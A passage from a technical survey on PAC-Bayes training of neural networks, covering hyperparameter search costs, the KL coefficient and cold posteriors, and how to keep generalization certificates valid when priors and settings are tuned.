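| Learning rate (one for the prior, one for the posterior) | Sets the step size | 0.001, 0.005, 0.01 | Above 0.01: divergence. Below 0.005: slow convergence |
| Momentum (one for each) | Smooths the steps | 0.95, 0.99 | None reported |
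| Dropout rate for the prior | Limits overfitting | Five, from 0 to 0.3 | Low error on the prior's own data, higher error elsewhere |
| Clipping level | Keeps the loss bounded | $10^{-5}$ | Above $10^{-2}$: a distorted loss and worse training |
| KL coefficient | Weakens the penalty | Five, from $10^{-5}$ to $10^{-1}$ | Too low: a loose certificate. Too high: underfitting |

The learning rate and momentum appear twice because the prior and posterior trained best with different values. Bound-based training does remove the need to choose when to stop. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues trained posteriors for up to 1,000 epochs and saw no overfitting.

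### 1,260 combinations against 30

With a learnt prior, the grid has seven prior scales, six pairs of learning rate and momentum for the posterior, the same six for the prior, and five dropout rates, which makes 7 × 6 × 6 × 5 = 1,260 combinations. The grid for the ordinary networks has the same learning rates, momenta and dropout rates, which makes 6 × 5 = 30 combinations.

The full grid has 1,260 combinations, but the number of runs may have been smaller. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues describe a grid search over all the settings without giving a total. The one search they plot has more than 600 runs, all on a tenth of the MNIST training set. They also found a learning rate of 0.001 too slow, and leaving it out reduces the count to 560 combinations, against 20 for ordinary SGD.

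Nearly all the extra combinations come from searching the two stages jointly. Training the prior has the same 30 combinations as the baseline, and each of the 30 networks can start 42 different posterior runs. Picking the best prior first, using validation images from the prior's own share of the data, would take only 30 + 42 = 72 runs. This could miss the best combination, but probably not by much when the posterior hardly moves from the prior.

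*Demystify Optimization and Generalization of Over-parameterized PAC-Bayesian Learning* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2022) reports 85 minutes for one posterior run with a 13-layer network on CIFAR-10. At that rate, 1,260 runs would take 74 days on one graphics card, 72 runs would take about four days, and 30 runs would take less than two.

But 30 is too low a count for the way people usually train networks. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues kept their baseline simple by leaving out weight decay, data augmentation, batch normalisation and cyclical learning rates, all of which they mention as common in stronger CIFAR-10 models. In *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026), Cheng, Odgers and Fortuin also tune the batch size and the halving of the learning rate for their Bayesian networks, and their SGD baseline uses weight decay.

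Most of these choices would enlarge both grids, because a bound-trained network also needs a batch size and a learning-rate schedule. Weight decay is an exception, since the KL penalty takes its place. Trying five strengths of weight decay would raise the count for ordinary SGD to 150. That is about an eighth of the 1,260 in the full grid for bound training, but about twice the 72 in its staged search, although the ordinary search could also be done in stages.

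Bound-based training needs no validation set, but that is a modest benefit for so much extra hyperparameter search. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues chose among their runs by the certificate, with a small correction for trying many. For the ordinary networks, they held out 2,400 of the 60,000 MNIST images (4%) and 2,500 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images (5%) for validation.

### What the KL coefficient buys

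The KL coefficient comes from Bayes by Backprop, a method that Blundell and colleagues introduced in 2015 for training Bayesian neural networks. Its objective is

$$f_{\text{BBB}}(Q) = \hat L(Q) + \eta\,\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)}{n}.$$

If $\hat L$ is the plain cross-entropy, the Bayesian derivation gives $\eta = 1$. Blundell and colleagues treated $\eta$ as a free setting and chose it with validation data.

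Lowering $\eta$ has some of the effect of widening the prior. Setting $\eta = 0.01$ penalizes the means as weakly as a prior ten times as wide, but without the extra noise that a wide prior brings. The weaker penalty applies only in training, because the certificate still includes the full KL divergence from the narrow prior.

Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues measured the trade-off by adding a small coefficient to all their objectives for the convolutional MNIST network. They give it as 0.0001 in the text but 0.001 in the caption of the results table. Test errors are for the stochastic predictor, and each arrow goes from the value without the coefficient to the value with it.

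| Prior | Objective | Test error (%) | KL per example (nats) | Certificate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data-free | Classic | 8.7 → 3.4 | 0.062 → 0.217 | 22.77 → 28.46 |
| Data-free | Quadratic | 5.1 → 3.1 | 0.104 → 0.217 | 21.65 → 28.24 |
| Data-free | Lambda | 4.0 → 2.2 | 0.126 → 0.300 | 22.02 → 32.41 |
| Learnt | Classic | 1.23 → 1.06 | 0.000 → 0.010 | 1.66 → 2.96 |
| Learnt | Quadratic | 1.04 → 1.01 | 0.000 → 0.010 | 1.55 → 2.96 |
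| Learnt | Lambda | 1.06 → 0.92 | 0.001 → 0.016 | 1.86 → 3.54 |

With a data-free prior and the quadratic objective, tuning the coefficient cuts the test error by two-fifths but adds 6.6 percentage points to the certificate. With a learnt prior, the trade-off is poor because the certificate nearly doubles while the test error falls by at most 0.17 points, not much more than the sampling error for 10,000 test images. Only the lambda objective reaches the ordinary network's 0.92% test error.

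The KL divergence only doubled, which is surprisingly little given how weak the penalty had become. At the published loss and KL divergence, the quadratic objective without the coefficient gives the KL term a weight of 1.07 relative to the loss. With $\eta = 0.001$ the weight is about 0.004, or 260 times smaller (1,900 times smaller with $\eta = 0.0001$). One likely reason the divergence didn't rise more is that Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues still selected runs by their certificates. A learning rate or prior scale that let the posterior move far would have given a loose certificate and been discarded in the search. So the choice of other settings probably helped limit the KL divergence when the penalty was too weak to do so.

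Selecting by certificate also makes it impossible to tune the coefficient for accuracy. When Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues searched five coefficients for the Bayes by Backprop objective, the selection always chose 0.1, the largest on offer. They note that smaller ones sometimes gave better test errors. Anyone who wants those errors has to go back to validation data, and multiplying the full grid by five coefficients gives 6,300 combinations. (A coefficient also blurs the differences between the bound objectives, since it changes the very weight on which they differ.)

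### Bound-based training and cold posteriors

Bayesian deep learning has a closely related puzzle, called the cold posterior effect. By Bayes' rule, the posterior is proportional to the prior times the likelihood, which is the probability that the model assigns to the training labels. In 2020 Wenzel and colleagues reported that Bayesian neural networks often predict better if this posterior is raised to the power $1/T$ with a *temperature* $T$ below 1, which concentrates it around its peak.

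The KL coefficient is nearly the same thing. If $Q$ could be any distribution, minimising the Bayes by Backprop objective with plain cross-entropy would give

$$Q(w) \propto P(w)\; p(\text{labels}\mid w)^{1/\eta},$$

so $\eta$ is a temperature applied to the likelihood alone. Cooling the prior as well only narrows it if it is Gaussian, and a change of prior scale can undo that.

The bound objectives are very warm on this scale. The quadratic run above divides cross-entropy by 11.5, so a weight of 1.07 on the KL term corresponds to a temperature of about 12. With the added coefficient, the temperature is about 0.05 or 0.006, depending on which published value is right. Practitioners of Bayesian deep learning often find $T = 1$ too warm, so it is unsurprising that networks trained at $T = 12$ underfit.

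Zhang (2024), in *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks*, showed that a misspecified prior or likelihood, which other researchers had blamed for the cold posterior effect, produces it only when the Bayesian posterior underfits. Zhang also showed that a posterior with the likelihood tempered in this way is an ordinary Bayesian posterior for a different prior and likelihood, so tuning $T$ amounts to choosing among models.

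Another cause is treating the weights as independent, so it applies directly to PAC-Bayes training. In *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance*, Odgers, Riegler and colleagues (2026) studied linear regression with a correct prior and likelihood. They proved that the predictions of an independent Gaussian posterior vary too much, on average, at inputs distributed like the training data. This happens even though the posterior has too little variance over the weights, as the usual view holds.

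A small example shows how large the excess can be. Suppose that the prior variance of each weight is 1, that the training inputs all lie along one direction spread evenly over $d$ weights, and that the data reduce the exact posterior's variance for a prediction in that direction from 1 to 0.01. The best independent Gaussian sets each weight's variance to $1/(1+99/d)$, and the prediction has this same variance:

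| Weights, $d$ | Exact posterior | Independent Gaussian |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.50 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

With 10,000 weights, the data barely reduce the noise in the predictions, because each weight could vary freely if the others compensated. Odgers and colleagues show an extreme case in which the predictive variance stays at its prior value as the number of weights grows. Cooling the posterior multiplies every variance by $T$ and leaves the means unchanged, so a temperature of about 0.01 corrects the last row. For inputs unlike the training data, the predictive variance is too small instead, and a warm posterior matches the exact one better.

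Experiments with deep networks are consistent with this explanation. Cheng and colleagues varied the temperature from 1 down to $10^{-7}$ on three image datasets, with four families of prior and several ways of approximating the posterior. The cold posterior effect was pronounced for the two methods that use independent Gaussians and weaker for methods that represent the posterior by a set of networks. The family of prior made almost no difference. Even at their best temperatures, the independent Gaussians were the weakest of the methods tested, so tuning the coefficient in PAC-Bayes training is unlikely to remove all of the disadvantage of using them.

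Using no noise may give the best accuracy. Pitas and Arbel report in *The Fine Print on Tempered Posteriors* (2023) that, for Gaussian approximations fitted around a trained network, the coldest temperature was often the best. When noise improved the calibration of the predicted probabilities, it lowered test accuracy.

### Temperature as a parameter of a bound

Pitas and Arbel had earlier proposed a PAC-Bayes explanation in *Cold Posteriors through PAC-Bayes* (2022). They start from a bound that contains a temperature. Their symbol $\lambda$ is the inverse of the usual temperature, so it becomes $1/\eta$ here. For any $\eta > 0$ that the user fixes in advance, with probability at least $1-\delta$ and for every $Q$,

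$$L(Q) \le \hat L(Q) + \frac{\eta}{n}\Big[\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P) + \log\frac1\delta + \Psi(\eta)\Big],$$

$$\Psi(\eta) = \log\,\mathbb{E}_{w\sim P}\,\mathbb{E}_{S'}\Big[e^{(n/\eta)\,(L(w)-\hat L_{S'}(w))}\Big],$$

where $S'$ is a fresh sample of $n$ examples. The term $\Psi$ doesn't depend on $Q$. With cross-entropy as the loss and $\eta = 1$, minimising the bound is therefore the same as ordinary variational inference. But nothing in the theorem favours $\eta = 1$. A lower $\eta$ shrinks the KL penalty and increases $\Psi$, and the best value depends on how fast $\Psi$ grows.

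They tested this by fixing the mean of a Gaussian posterior at a trained network and letting the temperature change only its variance. On three regression datasets and MNIST, the bound closely followed the test loss as the temperature changed. (One sentence of the paper has the effect backwards, saying that much colder temperatures typically worsen test performance.)

The explanation is reasonable, but it doesn't give a way to choose $\eta$. Computing $\Psi$ requires the true risk of networks drawn from the prior, which is unknown in practice. For this reason, Pitas and Arbel call their bounds oracle bounds. They also estimate some terms by sampling, without bounding the error.

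Replacing $\Psi$ with something computable also reverses the advice. For a loss between 0 and 1, $\eta\Psi/n$ is at most $1/(8\eta)$, which turns the inequality into Catoni's bound. Its best coefficient is

$$\eta = \sqrt{\frac{n}{8\,(\mathrm{KL}+\log(1/\delta))}},$$

or about 1.1 for 6,000 nats and 60,000 examples. With cross-entropy divided by 11.5, that is again a temperature of about 13. A cold optimum appears only if the true $\Psi$ is much smaller than its worst case, and a user with a data-free prior has no way to certify that it is.

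### Choosing the coefficient without a grid

The simplest proposal is to set $\eta = n/d$, where $n$ is the number of training examples and $d$ is the number of weights. Harvey, Petrov and Hughes (2025) propose this in *Learning Hyperparameters via a Data-Emphasized Variational Objective*, for networks with far more weights than training examples and a Gaussian posterior with the same variance for every weight. They multiply the likelihood term by $d/n$, which is equivalent.

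To support the formula, Harvey and colleagues prove that in a regression model the posterior variance returns to the prior variance as $d$ grows when $\eta = 1$, but not when $\eta = n/d$. The small example above suggests why $n/d$ is about the right size. If the data vary equally in $r$ directions, spread evenly over the weights, the coefficient that gives the independent Gaussian the exact predictive variance is $r/d$. Since $n$ examples span at most $n$ directions, this coefficient is at most $n/d$.

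On 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, a large pretrained network reached 28.6% accuracy with $\eta = 1$ and 87.3% with $\eta = n/d$. The new objective also let Harvey and colleagues learn other settings, such as the prior variance, by gradient descent in the same run. This cut the search from more than 88 hours to less than three, with comparable accuracy.

The formula gives $\eta = 0.07$ relative to plain cross-entropy for the fully connected MNIST network with 838,000 weights, and 0.004 for a CIFAR-10 network with 13 million weights. These values may be a good starting point for accuracy, but they are likely to produce a loose certificate. Weighting the likelihood by $d/n$ is equivalent to training on $d/n$ copies of the dataset, but the copies are not new independent examples, so the $n$ in the certificate stays the same.

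Ng, van der Heide and colleagues (2024), in *Temperature Optimization for Bayesian Deep Learning*, learn the temperature from the data. They raise the network's predicted probabilities to the power $1/T$, renormalise them, and use SGD to find the weights and temperature that jointly maximise the likelihood of the training labels. They stop when performance on a validation set no longer improves. They then sample from the Bayesian posterior once, at that temperature, instead of once for each of the nine values in a grid. This was about four times faster than the grid search for small regression models and eight times faster for image classifiers.

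On CIFAR-10 with data augmentation, the learnt temperature and the grid both gave 92.8% accuracy, compared with 88.4% at $T=1$ and 91.9% for SGD. On one regression dataset, Concrete, however, $T=1$ had a lower squared error than the colder learnt temperature (0.075 against 0.082), though the difference is within the noise. Ng and colleagues caution that a badly tuned optimiser can give a poor temperature and that they have no guarantee for general networks. Their posteriors also come from a sampling algorithm rather than independent Gaussians, for which the best temperature may be quite different.

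*Predictive performance of power posteriors* (2024) shows that if the posterior concentrates as data accumulate, the temperature hardly affects predictions in moderate samples, so there is little reason to tune it. Ng and colleagues point out that this result doesn't extend to neural networks with more weights than examples.

Some researchers change the coefficient during training. KL annealing raises it from 0 to 1, so that the network can fit the data before the full penalty applies, but the schedule is another setting to choose. Zhang connects this practice with Recursive PAC-Bayes, which updates the posterior in stages and bounds each stage's loss relative to a scaled-down version of the previous stage's loss. *Unlocking Tuning-free Generalization* (2023) trains the prior as well as the posterior, aiming to rely less on tuning.

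None of these methods has replaced grid search. In late 2026, Cheng and colleagues still advised practitioners to tune the temperature on validation data before putting effort into choosing a prior.

### Predicting good settings before training

Huang and colleagues tried to avoid most of the training runs by predicting the certificate. Their method uses the neural tangent kernel, a matrix that measures how similarly the network's outputs on each pair of training examples respond to small changes in the weights. In an extremely wide network, this matrix hardly changes during training, so one can calculate the result of training from the initial matrix.

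They apply this to the Bayes by Backprop objective with squared loss, treating the posterior noise as fixed. The trained network's average prediction for an input $x$ is then approximately

$$\hat f(x) = \Theta(x,X)\left(\Theta(X,X) + \frac{\eta}{\sigma_0^2}\,I\right)^{-1} Y,$$

where $\Theta$ is the kernel, $X$ and $Y$ are the training inputs and labels, and $I$ is the identity matrix. This is kernel ridge regression, a standard method with a known solution. The KL coefficient and the prior scale affect the prediction only through the ratio $\eta/\sigma_0^2$, which confirms that the two settings overlap. From the same quantities, Huang and colleagues derive a score that stands in for the certificate and takes about two minutes to compute.

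They searched nine values for the prior's share of the data, nine KL coefficients and eight prior scales, 648 combinations in all. The table compares the combination that had the best actual certificate to the one they picked using the score. Both searches used learnt priors.

| Network | Certificate: full search | Certificate: score | Test error: full search | Test error: score | Hours: full search | Hours: score |
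|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 4.3% | 4.8% | 1.9% | 2.1% | 65 | 22 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 2.5% | 3.5% | 0.9% | 1.7% | 346 | 22 |
| CIFAR-10, fully connected | 53.8% | 54.9% | 48.4% | 49.1% | 140 | 22 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 19.7% | 19.7% | 15.1% | 15.1% | 918 | 22 |

For the convolutional network on CIFAR-10, choosing by the score gave an equally good combination in about a fortieth of the time. Huang and colleagues say that the score's choice is close to the best in every case, but for the convolutional network on MNIST the certificate is 40% larger and the test error nearly twice as high. The theory gives little reason to expect reliable choices here, since it assumes a randomly initialised prior and a width growing with at least the sixth power of the number of examples. A revised version, *Analyzing Deep PAC-Bayesian Learning with Neural Tangent Kernel*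 (2023), keeps the idea of a score that is quick to compute.

The score also covers only the settings that appear in the theory, so it doesn't help choose the learning rates, momenta or dropout rate, which account for 180 of the combinations at each prior scale in Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues' grid.

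## Keeping the guarantee valid when settings are tuned

In PAC-Bayes training, searching 1,260 combinations of settings and keeping the one with the lowest certificate does little harm to the statistical guarantee, provided that the user knows which choices to count.

### Which settings are free

Once the prior is fixed, the theorem holds with probability at least $1-\delta$ for all posteriors simultaneously. Suppose someone trains six posteriors from the same prior, each with a different learning rate, and keeps the one with the lowest certificate. The bounds for all six hold together with that probability, so no correction is needed for choosing among them, even if the user looked at the certificate data to choose. The KL coefficient can be tuned without a correction for the same reason. It changes the training loss, but the certificate still contains the full KL divergence.

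With several priors there are several theorems, each with its own chance of failing. The user therefore has to pay for choosing among them.

| Setting | What it changes | Charge |
|---|---|---|
| Posterior's learning rate, momentum, batch size, stopping time | The posterior | None |
| KL coefficient, choice of bound objective | The posterior | None |
| Clipping level | The posterior, if the certificate is for the error rate | None |
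| $\lambda$ in the PAC-Bayes-lambda bound | Nothing, since the bound holds for every $\lambda$ at once | None |
| Prior scale, architecture | The prior | Logarithm of the number of options |
| Random seed for the initial weights | The prior, if it is centred on them | Logarithm of the number of options |
| Prior's learning rate, momentum, dropout rate | The prior | None if chosen on the prior's own data, otherwise the logarithm |
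| Prior's share of the data | The prior and the set of certificate examples | Logarithm of the number of options |
| A parameter that a bound requires in advance, such as Catoni's $\tau$ | The form of the bound | Logarithm of the number of options |

It is easy to misjudge which settings the bound must account for. With a data-free prior, rerunning an experiment with a new seed moves the prior's centre. Lamb and colleagues account for their choice of seed in the bound. The clipping level needs the same treatment only if the certificate is for the clipped cross-entropy itself, because the clipping level then defines the loss.

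A setting may be called a hyperparameter and still need no penalty in the bound when it is tuned. Reeb, Doerr and colleagues (2018) trained Gaussian processes, which are distributions over functions, for regression in *Learning Gaussian Processes by Minimizing PAC-Bayesian Generalization Bounds*. Bayesian users treat the assumed noise in the labels as a hyperparameter like any other. Because the prior does not depend on this noise, Reeb and colleagues tune it without a penalty, but they add one for tuning the settings that shape the prior.

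### The charge for choosing among priors

Take $C$ priors $P_1,\dots,P_C$, all fixed before anyone looks at the certificate data, and apply the theorem to each with failure probability $\delta/C$. The chance that any of them fails is at most $C\cdot\delta/C=\delta$. So with probability at least $1-\delta$, for every $j$ and every $Q$,

$$\mathrm{kl}\big(\hat L(Q)\,\|\,L(Q)\big)\le\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P_j)+\log(2\sqrt n/\delta)+\log C}{n}.$$

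Choosing adds a penalty of $\log C$ nats, and this increases $K$ by $\log(C)/n$, where $n$ is the number of examples on which the user computes the certificate.

*Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale* (2018) gets the same charge without dividing up $\delta$. Let $P$ be the equal mixture of the $C$ priors. Its density is at least $1/C$ times the density of each $P_j$, so $\log(q/p)\le\log(q/p_j)+\log C$ everywhere, and averaging over $Q$ gives

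$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)\le\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P_j)+\log C.$$

Choosing among priors is therefore no worse than using one broader prior from the start. Reeb and colleagues give a version with unequal weights, where choosing a prior with weight $p_j$ in the mixture adds a penalty of $\log(1/p_j)$.

The table shows the result for a posterior with 1% training error and a KL divergence of 3 nats, with $\delta=0.025$. It does not include the error from sampling networks.

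| Priors | Charge (nats) | Added to $K$, 30,000 examples | Certificate, 30,000 examples | Added to $K$, 500 examples | Certificate, 500 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.32% | 0 | 4.5% |
| 210 | 5.3 | 0.00018 | 1.38% | 0.011 | 5.8% |
| 1,260 | 7.1 | 0.00024 | 1.40% | 0.014 | 6.2% |
| 42 million | 17.6 | 0.0006 | 1.51% | 0.035 | 8.4% |

The figure of 42 million comes from Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues, who use it to show that even an extremely large search would not change their MNIST certificates significantly. That is roughly right, but they describe $\log(C)/30{,}000$ as the most that the correction could add to the upper bound, when it is the amount the correction adds to $K$. When the bound is tight, the certificate rises by more than $K$ does. In the example, 1,260 priors add 0.00024 to $K$ and about 0.0009 to the certificate. With 500 examples, the correction is no longer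 negligible.

The penalty for searching their grid can also be smaller than its 1,260 combinations suggest. The grid contains only 210 different priors (seven scales, six optimiser settings and five dropout rates), because the remaining factor of six comes from the posterior's learning rate and momentum. If the user chose the prior's optimiser settings and dropout rate using only the prior's share of the data, the penalty would cover just the seven scales and fall to 1.9 nats.

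The correction for choosing among priors depends on how many were available, including those never tried. A search program that uses earlier certificates to decide what to run next might visit only 50 points of a grid, but which 50 depends on the data, so the correction has to cover the whole grid.

Selecting a model on a test set requires the same logarithmic correction. If the best of 1,260 models has a 1% error rate on 10,000 test images, the 95% test-set bound is 1.52%, compared with 1.26% for a model chosen beforehand. The uncorrected test error can be more misleading. If all 1,260 models had a true error of 1% and their mistakes were independent, the lowest test error would be about 0.7%. The real effect is smaller because models trained on the same data make many of the same mistakes. PAC-Bayes has a small advantage here, since its correction is 1.8 nats smaller because it covers 210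 priors instead of all 1,260 models.

### Settings that vary continuously

A prior scale can take infinitely many values, and $\log C$ would then be infinite. Dziugaite and Roy solve this with a grid that becomes finer towards zero. They allow only prior variances of the form

$$\sigma_0^2=c\,e^{-j/b},\qquad j=1,2,3,\dots,$$

with $c=0.1$ and $b=100$, so neighbouring values differ by 1%. The value numbered $j$ gets failure probability $6\delta/(\pi^2j^2)$. These probabilities add up to $\delta$, since the sum of $1/j^2$ is $\pi^2/6$, and the charge for ending at $j$ is $2\log j+\log(\pi^2/6)$ nats.

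During training, they treat the variance as continuous and replace $j$ by $b\log(c/\sigma_0^2)$ in the loss. Afterwards, they round the variance up or down to the neighbouring grid value that gives the better bound. Training starts at a variance of $e^{-6}$, where $j$ is about 370 and the penalty for choosing the variance is 12.3 nats, which is negligible next to the 5,144 nats of KL divergence in their best run.

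A coarser grid (smaller $b$) reduces the penalty for searching over the grid, but in a large network the rounding error can increase the bound's KL term by much more. If training has found the best variance for a network with $d$ weights, rounding it by half a step raises the KL divergence by about $d/(16b^2)$ nats. With 471,000 weights, this increase is about 3 nats at $b=100$ and about 290 at $b=10$, while the penalty is only 4.6 nats smaller at $b=10$.

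Other researchers use simpler grids. Reeb and colleagues round the logarithm of each prior parameter to two decimals between −6 and 6. This leaves 1,201 possible values, for a penalty of 7.1 nats per parameter, and the rounding had virtually no effect on the predictions. The ImageNet paper treats each continuous quantity as a 32-bit number, which can take at most $2^{32}$ values, so the penalty is at most 22 nats per quantity.

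All these penalties grow in proportion to the number of prior parameters. Using one variance for the whole network, or one per layer, adds almost nothing to the bound. On Reeb and colleagues' grid, a separate variance for each of 471,000 weights would add a penalty of more than three million nats, far too large for any certificate to be useful.

A covering argument avoids the rounding. Zhang, Ghosh and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Generalization of Complex Models under Unbounded Loss Using PAC-Bayes Bounds*, use one to justify training the prior's variances along with the posterior. They cover the set of allowed variances with small balls, apply the bound at the centre of each, and show that it changes little within a ball. For $k$ variances, the correction is

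$$\frac{k}{\gamma_1 n}\big(1+\log(\cdots)\big),$$

where $\gamma_1$ is the lowest value they allow for a parameter of their bound. The logarithm contains the size of the network and the range of the variances.

Zhang and colleagues treat that logarithm as nearly constant and conclude that the correction is small if $k$ is much smaller than $n$. This is right, but the size of the logarithm also matters. With their value of $\gamma_1=0.5$, 15 variances and 50,000 examples, the fraction is 0.0006. For a network with ten million weights and the range of variances they search, the logarithm is near 50 by a rough calculation, which makes the correction about 0.03 on the scale of cross-entropy. That is tolerable, but not negligible for a network with a low loss.

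### Parameters of the bound itself

Some bounds contain a parameter that the user has to fix in advance. In Catoni's bound, for example, the best value of $\tau$, the constant that multiplies the KL term, depends on the KL divergence itself, which is known only after training. Substituting the best $\tau$ anyway gives $\hat L(Q)+\sqrt{(\mathrm{KL}+\log(1/\delta))/2n}$. This is the square-root bound without its $\log(2\sqrt n)$ term, which is 5.8 nats at 30,000 examples, and the theorem does not justify omitting it. *When Is Accuracy Evidence?* (2026) warns against "silently taking a post-hoc infimum" in this way. Its remedies are a union bound, a grid, a prior over the parameter, or a theorem that allows the parameter to depend on the data.

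The grid adds little to the bound here too. Eight values of $\tau$, each double the last, cover every case in which $\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\log(1/\delta)$ lies between 1 and 30,000 nats. The union bound over these values adds $\log 8 \approx 2.1$ nats to that sum, and the part of the bound that depends on $\tau$ stays within about 6% of its minimum. *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (2024) describes a more general method, which divides the possible outcomes into slices, finds the best parameter for each slice without using the data, and applies the union bound across the slices.

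Lamb and colleagues instead give a version of Catoni's bound that holds for all values of its parameter at once, so they can minimise over the parameter without adding a penalty to the bound. The result is equivalent to inverting the PAC-Bayes-kl bound, which has no such parameter.

### Other failure probabilities

The certificate also depends on an estimate from a random sample of networks drawn from the posterior, which has its own failure probability $\delta'$. The sample can underestimate the training error for any posterior, so the posterior's settings do count toward this correction. If someone evaluates all 1,260 combinations and reports the lowest certificate, each estimate should use $\delta'/1{,}260$. With 150,000 sampled networks per estimate and a training error of 5%, this raises the allowance for sampling error from 0.0018 to 0.0028.

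The user can easily avoid even this by choosing among the runs with rough estimates and then drawing a fresh sample of networks for the chosen run. The original $\delta'$ is then enough, because the new draws played no part in the choice. Clerico and colleagues compare settings with 10,000 networks and certify with 150,000, which works this way as long as the final draws are new.

*From Privacy to Generalization* (2026) trains the prior on the same data used to compute the certificate, using a noisy form of SGD that limits the influence of any single example. A quantity called max-information limits how much the resulting prior can depend on the data, and the bound adds it to the KL divergence. This limit can also fail, which gives the certificate a third source of failure. With 100 combinations of training settings and 10 prior variances, the paper divides the failure probability for the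 max-information by 100 and adds $\log 1{,}000$, or 6.9 nats, for the choice of prior.

### What does break the guarantee

The worst mistake is to fit the prior to the certificate data and treat it as fixed. Dziugaite and Roy's network trained on random labels had a training error of 0.7% and a test error of 50%. If we centre a very narrow prior on those trained weights and also use it as the posterior, the KL divergence is zero, and the formula gives a certificate below 1% for a network that does no better than guessing. A union bound over possible priors can't repair this, because the prior's centre has 472,000 coordinates, each of which would need its own grid, and the resulting correction would be too large.

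Quoting the best of many certificates as if it were the only one is a milder error. If each of 210 certificates can fail with probability 0.025, those probabilities add up to more than 1, so the theorem gives no guarantee for the lowest certificate. In practice the error usually makes little difference. A reader who knows the training error, the KL divergence, the number of examples and the number of priors can add the missing correction, but can't correct for a search that wasn't reported. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues' published certificates seem to omit the correction, but for their MNIST networks with learnt priors it is only around a tenth of a percentage point.

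Architectures raise a harder version of this problem. Researchers have designed networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 for many years, and they reuse the layer types, activation functions and initial weights that worked. The architecture determines which functions are likely under the prior, so if the network was designed using these images, the prior depends on them, even if its weights are random. Strictly, this invalidates most certificates on standard benchmarks, and nobody knows how many alternatives the field has tried. But the correction needed grows only with the logarithm of that number. Even if researchers had effectively chosen among a billion designs, it would be 21 nats, or 0.0007 per example with 30,000 examples, so the problem seems to weaken the claim of rigour more than it would change the bounds' values.

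A pretrained model can carry much more information about the data than an architecture can. Lamb and colleagues state that their bound needs the original judge to be independent of the certificate sample. Freezing the judge's weights doesn't ensure this. Two of their data sets, BeaverTails and OpenAI Content Moderation, appeared in 2023, before the Llama Guard 3 judges. If a judge's developers had trained it on one of these sets, the certificate on that set would be invalid. Preprocessing, such as standardising the inputs with the mean and spread of all the training images, can cause the same problem on a tiny scale.

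Tuning on the test set makes the reported test error too optimistic. If the user tunes only the posterior this way, the certificate remains valid because it is computed from other data and holds however the posterior is chosen. If the user chooses between priors by comparing networks trained only on the prior's share of the data, the chosen prior is still independent of the certificate examples. But if the user compares the test errors of the finished posteriors, the choice of prior depends on the certificate examples, because the posteriors were trained on them. The bound must then include the $\log C$ term, even though no one has looked at a certificate.

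A user who doesn't want to count the settings tried can fix every aspect of the prior first, using only the data set aside for it. If necessary, they can split that data again to compare different scales for the prior. They can then tune the posterior on all the data without limit.

### Choosing settings by minimising a bound

If the penalty for tuning is this small, the bound can replace the validation set for choosing settings. Ambroladze and colleagues did this for support vector machines in 2007, and a grid search for the lowest bound gave about the same test error as ten-fold cross-validation. Reeb and colleagues trained Gaussian processes by minimising the bound over the prior's parameters with gradient descent, including the penalty in the loss. The resulting bounds were often less than half those of Gaussian processes trained in other ways.

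Cherian, Taube and colleagues (2020) tried this on a much larger scale in *Efficient Hyperparameter Optimization By Way Of PAC-Bayes Bound Minimization*. Gradient methods can tune millions of settings to lower the error on a validation set, but with so many settings the model overfits that set. Using a grid doesn't help, because at seven nats per setting, 12 million settings would incur a penalty of about 85 million nats.

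Their bound compares two distributions over weights. The posterior is what noisy gradient descent produces on the training set. The prior is what a differentially private version of the same algorithm (one that limits the influence of any single example) produces on the validation set. Each step adds Gaussian noise, so the KL divergence breaks up into a sum over steps, and the part of it that the settings can change depends on how far the two gradients differ. This leads to the objective

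$$\hat L_{\text{val}}+\zeta\sqrt{\sum_t\mathbb{E}\,\big\|\nabla\hat L_{\text{train}}(w_t)-\nabla\hat L_{\text{val}}(w_t)\big\|^2},$$

where $w_t$ are the weights at step $t$. It penalises settings under which the two data sets pull the weights in different directions.

In one experiment, Cherian and colleagues selected features for a linear model from 500 candidates, only two of which had a real relation to the labels. Selecting by validation error kept adding useless features, while selecting by the new objective picked the two relevant ones. In another experiment, they gave every weight of an 18-layer network its own weight decay, more than 12 million settings, and tuned them with 50 training and 50 validation images. Tuning on validation error alone raised validation accuracy to at least 98%, but accuracy on new images was far lower. Adding the penalty improved test accuracy and kept it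 stable. Across six combinations of network and data set, final test accuracy with the penalty was 12% better than with a simple rule that picked the smallest weights among the models with the highest validation accuracy.

These are good results for a regulariser, but they come without a useful guarantee, because the constants in the proof make the bound vacuous, as Cherian and colleagues acknowledge. The method replaces millions of settings with one, $\zeta$, which still needs tuning on other data. They chose it by a grid search on out-of-sample error, although the results were qualitatively the same over a wide range of values.

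The most recent papers again use small grids and valid certificates. *From Privacy to Generalization* selects among its 1,000 combinations by certificate, and Lamb and colleagues choose among nine configurations of a judge, with a 4-bit penalty for the choice. Apart from the loss of accuracy on Egida described earlier, choosing by certificate did about as well as choosing by validation. Its test error was slightly lower on OpenAI Content Moderation (0.164 against 0.170) and BeaverTails (0.213 against 0.215), and slightly higher on Aegis (0.287 against 0.284). The 4-bit penalty did not cause the loss on Egida, because it adds the same amount to the bound for every configuration.

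## Whether a tighter bound trains a better model

Training on a bound and choosing hyperparameters by certificate both work only if networks with lower certificates also tend to make fewer errors. Much of the research on new objectives assumes that a tighter bound strengthens this link. That is partly right, since tighter bounds tend to give better certificates, but in published experiments they often give less accurate networks.

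### What training takes from a bound

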